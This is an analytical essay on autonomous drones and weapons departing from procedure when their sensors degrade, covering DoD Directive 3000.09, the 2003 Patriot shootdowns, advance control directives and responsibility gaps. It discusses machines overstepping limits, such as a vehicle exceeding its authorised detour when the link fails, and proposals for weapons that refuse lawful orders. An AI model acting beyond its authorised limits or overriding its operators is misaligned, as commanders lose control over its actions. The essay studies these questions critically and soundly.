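#### Why a better sensor may be compulsory

The duty to verify can also require a departure. Suppose that 100 people pass along the road in smoke, 20 of them fighters and 80 civilians, and that the drone's two cameras perform as follows (the numbers are invented):

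| Camera in smoke | Fighters correctly identified | Civilians identified as fighters | Identifications that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 14 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 47% |
| Thermal | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% |

The thermal camera wrongly identifies 12 fewer civilians than the visual camera. If the drone carries one and has enough time to use it, following a procedure that specifies the visual camera is a weak defence, because the law requires all feasible precautions. The commander should have written an exception allowing the switch in advance, but if nobody did, switching is probably still the lawful choice.

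But a fifth of the people the thermal camera identifies as targets are still civilians. That leaves a lot of doubt, so the drone may have to use the better camera and still not be permitted to fire on what it shows. Although choosing a sensor and deciding to land were nearly one decision for the hospital drone, a weapon's choice of sensor has to be separate from the decision to fire. A rule that relaxes the requirements for choosing a sensor shouldn't relax those for firing.

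### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the American rules for weapons that lose their communications link. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

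The 2012 edition had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as a missile on a drone. The US Department of Defense required designers to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the system didn't select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. A drone could therefore finish an attack that a person had ordered before the link failed, but it couldn't select a new target.

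The 2023 edition replaced that one, and its policy section sets a broader limit. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do so, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. When the link is down, it can't obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

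Under this rule, an approved autonomous weapon that loses its link doesn't have to stop for that reason alone, provided it can still stay within its limits. It must also detect when it can't, but a weapon that has mistaken a decoy for a tank has no indication that anything is wrong. The directive does require tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which are more demanding than tests in bad weather.

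The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, according to a War on the Rocks article. The article calls such weapons increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, operating environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. Letting the armed drone identify people with a different camera might well count as such a change.

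#### Revisions in 2026

The directive may be out of date. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. During those 90 days, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure.

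The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine, a separate document, in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the same Bloomberg reporting, the new version envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present, but the doctrine allows for less human control than the official described.

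### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base against fast or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, seems to fit that description when it runs automatically. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

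A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them largely by how they fly. The battery also sends a radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a battery without the right codes.

#### The British Tornado

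In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to board of inquiry findings that the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

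The board found that several things had gone wrong together:

- **The classification rules were too broad.** They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought that they should have matched the threat from Iraq.
- **The IFF check failed.** The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two IFF modes, because of communications difficulties.
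- **The crew had little outside information.** The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so it reached its headquarters through another battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training favoured firing.** The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been a terrible choice against a real missile, and the crew had no good way to tell whether they were facing one.

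The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire, so a departure from procedure did not cause this accident. The board criticised the rules for being too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. The software also treated the missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, even though a broken transponder would also produce no reply. It needed an "unknown" result, as the hospital drone's person detector does.

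#### The American F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, writes that the missile track was false and that the commander ordered the launchers to be ready without meaning to order an attack. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready.

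A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, that air-defence units shared too little information, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, which did not occur. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, creating millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even at a rate of one fatal mistake per million encounters, two million encounters would produce two shootdowns on average.

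The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. This would help in a case like the F/A-18, if Scharre's account is right, because a person would have had to give a separate order to fire. It would help less in a case like the Tornado, where a person did decide to fire but had only the same misleading symbol as the software, much as a remote operator would have only the hospital drone's grey picture. That person lacked independent evidence, such as a headquarters record of which aircraft were returning.

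### Fixing the limits in advance

Devitt doesn't think a person has to supervise a weapon while it acts. Some machines react faster than a person can understand the situation, and others cross an ocean so slowly that no one could stay attentive. She proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand and record it in an **advance control directive**.

The preparation would take many hours in simulation. A commander, lawyers and technical experts would slow down the fast engagements and speed up the slow ones until people could follow each decision. The signed directive would then set out:

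- what the machine can do, and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it may operate in
- the missions and actions that the commander authorises
- legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures, and the records that the machine must keep

During the mission, the machine compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the matching actions. Devitt writes that it won't be able to deviate from what the commander authorised. Her directive is therefore a long set of written exceptions that gives the machine no discretion to depart from it. For the armed drone, the directive might allow use of the thermal camera to track people in smoke, forbid attacks based on that camera alone, and require the drone to return home if the link stays down for ten minutes.

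Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. She acknowledges plenty of evidence that these directives often have little connection to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. She tells militaries to take this evidence seriously, because war is, if anything, less predictable than illness. As an example, she cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

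She replies that a commander can restrict a machine in ways that a doctor can't restrict a disease. It may be possible to plan properly for a small set of functions and forbid the rest. This is fairly convincing for her less controversial examples, such as a robot searching a tunnel for trapped miners or a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship, but less convincing for a drone that has to judge people on a road.

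Degraded sensing creates a further difficulty because the machine relies on its sensors to match the situation to a scenario. If decoys make a village look like the column of trucks in scenario four, the machine will carry out scenario four without exceeding its authority. Simulation can expose some of these cases in advance. Devitt describes a wargaming tool that delays messages, corrupts data and adds errors to sensor readings, although it needs more development before it can be validated. A directive could also require evidence from another source that the enemy is unlikely to have fooled at the same time, and make holding fire the default when no scenario matches well.

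### Commanding by intent

Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful human command" for something looser than continuous human control. They start from mission command, a tradition dating back to the Prussian army, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They want to treat a machine as this kind of subordinate. Continuous control needs a continuous link, which an enemy can attack, so they would delegate authority to the machine before the link fails.

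In one fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. On the way, it raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey time. This is within the limit, so the vehicle only reports the change.

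Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour immediately. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway round and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle has exceeded its limit. They present this as mission command working as it should, because the commander wanted to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay, and a good human subordinate would have done the same. The timing supports their view. If the journey takes 40 minutes, the limit is 2 minutes and the detour adds 2 minutes 48 seconds. Waiting in the dead zone for one minute in the hope of an answer would have added more time than the 48 seconds by which the detour exceeds the limit.

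Even so, the method is open to doubt. A limit that the vehicle can override when the link fails applies only while the commander is listening, when it is needed least. Bad reception in rough country is also easy to foresee, so the commander could have added "if I don't answer within 30 seconds, take any covered detour of up to 10%". The vehicle would then have taken the same route under a written exception. The later approval is also weak evidence for the method, since by then the vehicle was already on the detour and the casualty was stable.

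Losing the link might reasonably widen a machine's authority to drive, hide or return to base, but it should never widen its authority to attack. A defender of mission command would argue that commanders under fire forget things, and that a subordinate who understands the purpose can fill the gaps. That argument works for an ambulance, but Hepworth and colleagues want their model to cover all military AI, including weapons. If a weapon gains freedom when it loses its link, anyone with a jammer can give it that freedom. A weapon that treated an unanswered message as permission would also violate the 2023 directive whenever it could no longer stay within its commander's intentions.

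### Weapons that weigh harms or refuse orders

A 2014 commission on drones chaired by David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that nobody could then programme autonomous weapons to conduct ground operations in line with the Geneva Conventions. Omand has since changed his mind. He argues in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from a June 2026 talk, that it should now be possible to train an AI to act ethically, and that this is becoming necessary because drone swarms and hypersonic missiles leave only seconds to respond.

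Omand lists the questions a person must answer before an attack: whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the identification is, what the attack would achieve, how many civilians it might harm, whether there is a less harmful way, and whether there is time to wait. He sees these as trade-offs between values. Commanders would assign the weights, and the machine would apply them and log the result. He thinks investigators could then examine the reasoning much more easily than a decision someone made in three seconds under fire. The machine would be applying stored human moral reasoning, and Omand doesn't claim that machines can be moral agents "in any philosophically robust sense".

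Omand's proposal has two problems when sensors are degraded. First, choosing good weights doesn't correct a wrong identification. If a decoy makes the software 95% sure of a target that isn't there, the log will show a careful decision based on a false number. Second, treating legitimacy as one more weight would bring back the earlier formula, in which a valuable enough mission outweighs any doubt. Omand could avoid this by making identification a fixed requirement and weighing only the other factors. He also accepts that some settings are easier than others, and contrasts a tethered mine in a declared minefield at sea with a weapon in a crowded city.

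DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) that may eventually provide evidence. It aims to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system handles it. DARPA chose seven contractors for the work in 2024. Its announcements describe goals but give no reason yet to think a machine can meet them.

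#### Refusing an order to attack

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), the lawyers Grimal and Pollard propose giving future machines the power to refuse orders. The machine would continuously verify the target and assess whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate. It would also reject an order that appeared to come from a human failing such as revenge or self-preservation, even if the order was otherwise lawful. A separate module would make each determination. They expect the duty to take feasible precautions to eventually require commanders to use such systems and respect their refusals.

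Countries differ on when soldiers may disobey orders. Grimal and Pollard describe the American rule as narrow because it covers only clearly unlawful orders. Germany also requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and useful for service. A machine that refused a lawful order because it detected that revenge motivated it would go further than the American rule allows.

Grimal and Pollard compare their machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects pilots' mistakes and which most people regard as an improvement. The comparison is apt because it also covers the risks. They mention in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. In both of the aircraft's fatal crashes, a false angle-of-attack reading caused the system to push the nose down repeatedly. A machine that corrects people needs accurate information, and a spoofed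 sensor could make it refuse to intercept a real missile.

Giving a machine the power to block an attack is much safer for civilians than giving it the power to start one, but it could endanger soldiers who are relying on the weapon. A reasonable compromise might let the machine block an attack on people when the identification is in doubt, but let the crew override it to fire at an incoming missile.

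### Whether a machine can follow the law at all

Kevin Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy and writes in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection in *LAWS and the Law*. He argues that following the laws of war as rules is much harder than engineers tend to assume, for three reasons.

First, the rules vary in kind. They range from concrete to very general, and they include both prohibitions and permissions. Second, they use vague language. Article 57(4) of the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and how strict this rule is depends entirely on what "reasonable" means. Third, nobody can apply the rules one at a time, because they qualify one another and have to fit past cases.

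Schieman illustrates the last point with ambulances. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles marked with the red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement have allowed soldiers to attack unmarked civilian vehicles even when they seemed to be providing medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Reconciling these rules requires a good deal of context.

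Degraded sensing makes his example even harder. If smoke or mud hides the red cross, the software reports "no emblem found", as it would for an unmarked vehicle, so even a machine that reasoned perfectly about the law could attack a protected ambulance. Before treating a vehicle as unmarked, the machine would need evidence that it could have detected an emblem, just as the hospital drone looks for the painted H before it looks for people.

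The best reply to Schieman is that a weapon must comply with the law but need not understand it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that machines should be compared with human soldiers, who break the laws of war fairly often. A machine has no fear or anger, can carry better sensors and can follow more cautious rules about civilians. If machines killed fewer civilians, soldiers' understanding of the law would be a poor reason to prefer them.

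Schieman has some sympathy for this, but he answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct wouldn't learn that attacking civilians is always forbidden. It would learn a rule close to that one, and nobody could be sure where the two differed. Such systems are also most reliable on cases similar to their training data. He was writing in early 2024 and allowed that progress might be quick. AI has since become considerably better at interpreting vague language, so his second difficulty is probably less serious now. Unfamiliar cases are a more lasting problem for weapons, because an enemy will look for them.

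An army can avoid much of this argument by giving machines tasks that need little legal interpretation, such as intercepting missiles, but the machines can still misidentify targets. In 2003, Patriot systems operating with broad classification rules twice mistook aircraft with silent transponders for incoming missiles.

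## Deciding who answers for a departure or a failure to depart

If the hospital drone comes down through smoke and injures a nurse, she may want to know what caused the accident, whose fault it was, who will pay for her treatment, and who will explain it to her. The answer to each question can be a different person or organisation.

Causal responsibility depends on whose actions contributed to the outcome. Whoever lit the nearby fire helped cause the accident, though hardly anyone would blame them for the landing. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. Devitt (2022), in the chapter *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, reserves blame for people who did something faulty, knew their situation, could have intervened and were free to choose. Legal liability is about who has to pay or face a penalty, and a hospital may have to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong. Accountability is the duty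 to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to accept the consequences. A manager who was on holiday during the flight can still be accountable for it.

### Four outcomes in smoke

Suppose smoke covers both the pad and the reserve site and the battery is nearly empty, so the drone has to land on the evidence of one camera. It can comply with its procedure and rely on the visual camera, or depart and rely on the thermal camera. With the earlier numbers, 1,000 landings of each kind would turn out roughly like this:

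| Decision | Landings that hit someone | Landings that hit no one |
|---|---|---|
| Complied: the visual camera showed no one | 22 | 978 |
| Departed: the thermal camera showed no one | 6 | 994 |

When the drone follows the procedure and hits someone, the hospital can truthfully explain the flight by pointing to the procedure, but that doesn't justify the procedure itself. Investigators still have to ask why a grey blur counted as confirmation under the procedure, and whether anyone had tested the procedure in smoke.

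Probably nobody investigates when the drone complies and the pad happens to be empty, even though the decision was just as bad. The hospital should treat these 978 landings as near misses, because they reveal the same fault without an injury.

If the drone departs from standard procedure and hits the nurse, the departure may still have been the best choice available. She should get compensation either way, since her injuries don't depend on how good the decision was. But punishing someone for choosing the thermal camera would discourage the choice that injures fewer people.

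The hospital should review harmless departures as carefully as harmful ones, because a bad decision can also end without injury. For example, a drone that landed in the staff car park without checking it first would usually hurt nobody. This standard is stricter than the American rule for pilots, who have to report a deviation only on request.

An organisation that judged decisions only by their results would punish 6 good ones and overlook 978 bad ones. Judging each decision by the information available at the time avoids this, but ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could easily have found out more. Devitt distinguishes recklessness, where a person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, where they never consider a probable harm. By this definition, never having thought about smoke may make a designer negligent rather than excuse them.

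The relevant time also depends on whose decision is being judged. The drone's decision has to be judged by its sensor readings in the last minute of the flight, but the procedure's author had months to think and could have run tests.

Responsibility is hard to assign when someone ignores a warning. In 2011 the bank UBS lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader, and an inquiry found that it had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether he should have, given how many false alarms fraud detectors produce. If only one degradation alarm in ten is real, a drone operator who dismisses an alarm without checking may have acted reasonably, and much of the fault may lie with whoever set the alarm's threshold.

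### Why harmful departures attract more punishment

People judge decisions by their outcomes even when they try not to. In a 1988 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and gave all participants the same information about the risks. Participants rated the decision worse when they were told the patient had died.

That bias affects compliance too, but when a departure ends in an accident, investigators can also point to someone who chose to leave the procedure, and can easily imagine that following it would have prevented the accident. When compliance causes harm, the procedure's author, the managers who approved it and everyone who had used it without complaint share the fault.

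There is also a reasonable argument for the asymmetry. If investigators can't reconstruct what the drone detected, they can't tell a careful departure from a careless one, and punishing harmful departures at least deters carelessness. This argument weakens as records improve.

Accountability can lead to excessive caution. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite political scientists who found that people who expect to be held to account avoid change and take fewer risks. They think software designed to reason about accountability shouldn't have this problem. That seems optimistic, because if engineers penalise a learning system for harmful departures and never for harmful compliance, its training favours compliance.

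### Who owes what

The hospital can reduce arguments after an accident by assigning duties before the first flight. A reasonable division would be:

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Procedure writer | State which conditions the tests covered, and write exceptions for foreseeable ones such as smoke |
| Manufacturer | Measure error rates, build degradation detection, disclose its limits and make the drone keep records |
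| Operator | Fly only within the stated conditions, decide how much discretion the drone has, and provide enough staff to help it |
| Commander (for a weapon) | Understand the weapon's limits, restrict where and when it operates, and withdraw it if it can't keep to the law |
| Remote assistant | Answer in time, use whatever independent evidence is available, and say "I can't tell" when that is true |

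In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias describes how responsibility traditionally passes from manufacturer to operator. The manufacturer specifies in the operating manual how the machine will behave, which gives the operator control over it, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

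On this account, a manufacturer keeps the risk from smoke unless it warns in the manual "do not rely on the visual camera in smoke", which passes the risk to the hospital. A warning shouldn't transfer all of the risk, though, because the hospital has no practical way to follow it if the drone can't recognise smoke and nobody is watching the pad.

The same problem can arise inside the hospital. It is unfair to make a remote assistant responsible for preventing unsafe landings if the assistant cannot stop one or is looking after forty other drones. Engineers call this a responsibility–authority double bind. It is also unfair if the assistant, like the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado, has no evidence independent of the automated system.

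### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that the traditional way of assigning responsibility fails for learning machines. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with poor visibility and a 20-minute radio delay, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible, because the technician had too little control, and that society bears the loss.

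Matthias then supposes that the rover steers itself and learns which terrain is easy to cross by storing pictures of ground it has already covered. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars, which nobody could have predicted. If responsibility requires control, neither is responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

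The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he argues that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he rejects blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. In his view, the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the people behind it, and punishing a machine accomplishes nothing. But he holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, because respect for the enemy demands at least that much and the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

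In Sparrow's example, the bombing was not a mistake and the aircraft understood the situation fully. A weapon with degraded sensors, by contrast, kills the wrong people because it misidentifies them. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical. His objection would apply to a weapon that often operates in smoke or under jamming if such mistakes were routine and nobody could answer for them.

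Both arguments have drawn several kinds of reply, which *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places between "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be bridged, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a reply close to the deflationist one, that a person was in control after all because the commander chose whether to activate the weapon. This works well if the commander knew that smoke was likely and that the weapon handled it badly, but less well if nobody could have known, because a person can choose to start a machine without knowing what it will do.

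Other philosophers have suggested that a senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, even if they didn't cause it. That would give the relatives someone to question, and it might make the senior person more careful about approving the weapon. But the agreement probably wouldn't make them blameworthy, because someone who accepts the blame for another person's crime doesn't become guilty of it.

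John Danaher argues, according to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), that gaps in responsibility are sometimes desirable because they spare people the burden of tragic moral choices. The argument has some appeal when a drone with an empty battery must come down somewhere. But accepting it would give manufacturers a commercial interest in describing ordinary negligence as tragedy.

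The gap is probably smaller for the hospital drone than Matthias's argument suggests. If the drone follows a table of exceptions, a person chose every response. Even if a neural network makes the choice, engineers can freeze the network before the first flight and measure how often it errs. Although nobody can predict whether a particular landing will go wrong, the person who decided that one wrong landing in so many thousand was acceptable can answer for that rate. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers. His argument applies best to machines that keep learning in service, since their error rates can change after the tests.

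It also helps to ask which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's duty to prevent harm). A good flight record can let the hospital explain an accident publicly even if nobody was culpable.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the more common problem may be that one person gets too much blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. This protects the company and the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, where the automation disconnected and the pilots had to take over a confusing aircraft within seconds.

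Devitt's main civilian example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Herzberg was wheeling a bicycle across the road, and the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because they produced too many false alarms. In 2017, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driver was on her phone, and the car alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact.

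Only the driver was criminally punished, though the history is a little more complicated than Devitt's statement that a judge held her solely liable. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the company settled with Herzberg's family. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. American accident investigators blamed her inattention but also Uber's inadequate safety management.

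The driver was partly at fault, because she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. Devitt argues that the company should have expected her attention to lapse. Researchers have known since the 1940s, from studies of radar operators, that people who monitor a mostly reliable system gradually stop paying attention. A job that requires them to stay attentive is badly designed, even when the person doing it is also at fault.

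### Bad, mad and cooked

Devitt applies the idea to soldiers. Militaries often explain civilian deaths by pointing to "bad apples", who kill on purpose, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. She adds "cooked apples", good people whose organisation puts them in situations where they can't decide well. An AI system might give them too little time to decide, hide the uncertainty in its advice, or present a recommendation so smoothly that they approve it without thinking. Society then blames them for the result, or they blame themselves.

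The political scientist Neta Crawford traces much civilian harm to rules of engagement, standard operating procedures and the law itself. Soldiers can cause this harm while following every instruction, so an inquiry that looks only for departures from procedure will miss it.

The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 killed 42 people. Devitt cites it as a crumple zone because twelve of the sixteen people involved were punished, including a general, the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, while nobody higher up answered for the systems they used. It was also a case of degraded sensing. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had moved further away after a suspected missile threat, which made its targeting less accurate, and its equipment led the crew to an empty field. The crew then picked a nearby building that seemed to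 match the description. The investigation also found that people had broken the rules of engagement, so the equipment was only part of the cause.

Blame is only one way operators can be harmed. Devitt also describes the "extreme moral witness", an operator who watches a target so closely that killing them does the operator lasting harm. Most drone pilots do not develop post-traumatic stress disorder; one study she cites found it in about 6% of American drone pilots.

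She proposes interviewing operators during trials and asking when they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgement, and capable of making the decision. If operators say they never felt able to reject the machine's advice, the military can fix that before anyone dies. These questions measure feelings, though, and an operator can feel in control of a system they barely influence.

### Measuring how much a person contributed

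Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure that influence directly. They calculate how much of the variation in a system's actions comes from the person and not the machine:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system carries out. The Y terms are everything the machine contributes: its measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's contribution is known, and the bottom line is the total uncertainty. The person's share is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 if it has no effect on the action.

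Suppose the drone recommends landing 80 times and aborting 20 times, and a remote operator makes the final choice. The operator overrules 4 of the 80 and 1 of the 20. Knowing the recommendation leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the operator's choice, compared with 0.78 bits without it. The operator's share is 0.29 / 0.78, or about 37%. If the operator overruled only 1% of each kind of recommendation, the share would be about 11%.

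Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless "noise" and leaves the decision to a person. They use signal detection theory, in which each observer gets a reading that tends to be higher for targets, though the readings for targets and noise overlap. An observer's sensitivity is the distance between the two average readings, measured in standard deviations. In their model, the person and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties, and the person combines both sources perfectly.

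In their main example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the person and machine put the same values on each kind of error. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%. If it is three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. The person still makes the final decision on every attack, but a rational person would nearly always accept the machine's advice. If the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor. In this model, it makes no difference whether the person must approve each attack or can only stop it.

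Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in laboratory experiments. Once they allowed for some systematic biases, it helped predict both what people did and how responsible they felt. This is decent evidence against the belief that a "human in the loop" guarantees human control.

Degraded sensing complicates the calculation. Smoke lowers the machine's sensitivity, so a nurse beside the pad should contribute more. The formula assumes that the person and the machine have separate information, which isn't true when a remote operator sees the same blurred picture. It also assumes that conditions stay stable over many decisions, but sensors usually degrade suddenly.

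#### Why a small share doesn't settle blame

The formula measures how much the operator influences decisions, not how good those decisions are. An operator who tossed a coin for every landing would not be conscientious but would score 100%, because the drone's recommendation would make no difference to the choice. One who approved everything without looking would score 0%, even if a glance out of the window would have prevented the accident, so a low score doesn't excuse the operator.

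The share is also an average over many decisions, while an inquiry is usually about one. The formula assigns whatever the person didn't contribute to "the machine", which can't pay compensation or feel guilty. It doesn't divide that remainder among the people who built the machine, chose its threshold and put it over the pad.

Douer and Meyer (2023) score how reasonable a single action was, given the information the person had. The score is e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's. If diverting the drone has an expected loss of 9.50 and using the thermal camera has an expected loss of 6.43, an operator who diverts scores e^−3.07, or about 5%. But if the hospital counted losses in units ten times as large, the same decision would score 74%. The ranking of the options is useful evidence, but the percentage means little unless everyone has agreed on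 the units beforehand.

### Machines that can give an account

Cranefield and Oren want software to take part in accountability. They describe three phases, taken from research on public administration. One party gives an account of what it did, the other questions it, and then the questioner reaches a judgement and chooses a remedy. The remedy can be punishment, compensation, a correction or a change that prevents the same thing from happening again.

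In one fictional example, robots from several countries work on an earthquake relief operation. A supply robot takes a detour to make way for a rescue robot, runs into an uncharted hazard and arrives hours late. By then, the wounded people waiting for it are much worse. The human operator asks the supply robot why it didn't request a new aerial map. It replies that its rules allow this only for high-priority missions and only if the map is at least a day old. The mission qualified, but the map was two hours old.

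This is harmful compliance, and a few questions are enough to identify the faulty rule. The operator lowers the age limit to one hour, sends a delivery drone with the supplies, and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later, several of them stop working as a result. The operator's supervisor holds the operator accountable and requires anyone who wants to cut maintenance to consult a technician first.

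The story is a good argument for questioning people and machines in the same process, since the worst decision in it was the operator's. It also shows how each accident can add another rule, a danger Cranefield and Oren recognise. They want remedies to apply only where needed. Their paper is a research agenda, so nobody yet knows how well a real robot would answer questions in such a process. Even if a machine can explain its own decisions, a person should still be responsible for it, because only a person can compensate anyone.

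### What a departure record must hold

The supply robot could answer only because it had kept the relevant information. Cranefield and Oren call this a trace: the state of the world at each decision, the options considered, the reasons for the choice and the results. For a departure caused by degraded sensing, the record needs some more specific entries. The hospital drone's might read:

| Entry | Example |
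|---|---|
| Sensor states | Visual camera: painted H not found for 25 seconds. Thermal camera: working. Raw images saved |
| Estimated error rates | Thermal miss rate in smoke 10%, range 5–20%, from staged trials |
| Rule left | Confirm with the visual camera that the pad is empty |
| Alternatives considered | Reserve site: closed by smoke. Hover: 40 seconds of battery left. Ask operator: no reply |
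| Authority | Emergency clause in the hospital's procedure, with the name of the person who approved it |
| Outcome | Landed. Nurse confirmed that the pad was empty |

The recorded error rates must be the ones the drone used at the time, even if later tests prove them wrong. Otherwise investigators can't tell a bad decision from a good one based on bad data. The authority entry should also show any human override, because under Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, a user who overrides a refusal accepts liability.

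The drone should make the same record whenever it detects degraded sensing and still follows the standard procedure. If it records only departures, the hospital will have plenty of evidence against departures but none of the harm caused by following the procedure.

### What the law requires companies to record and report

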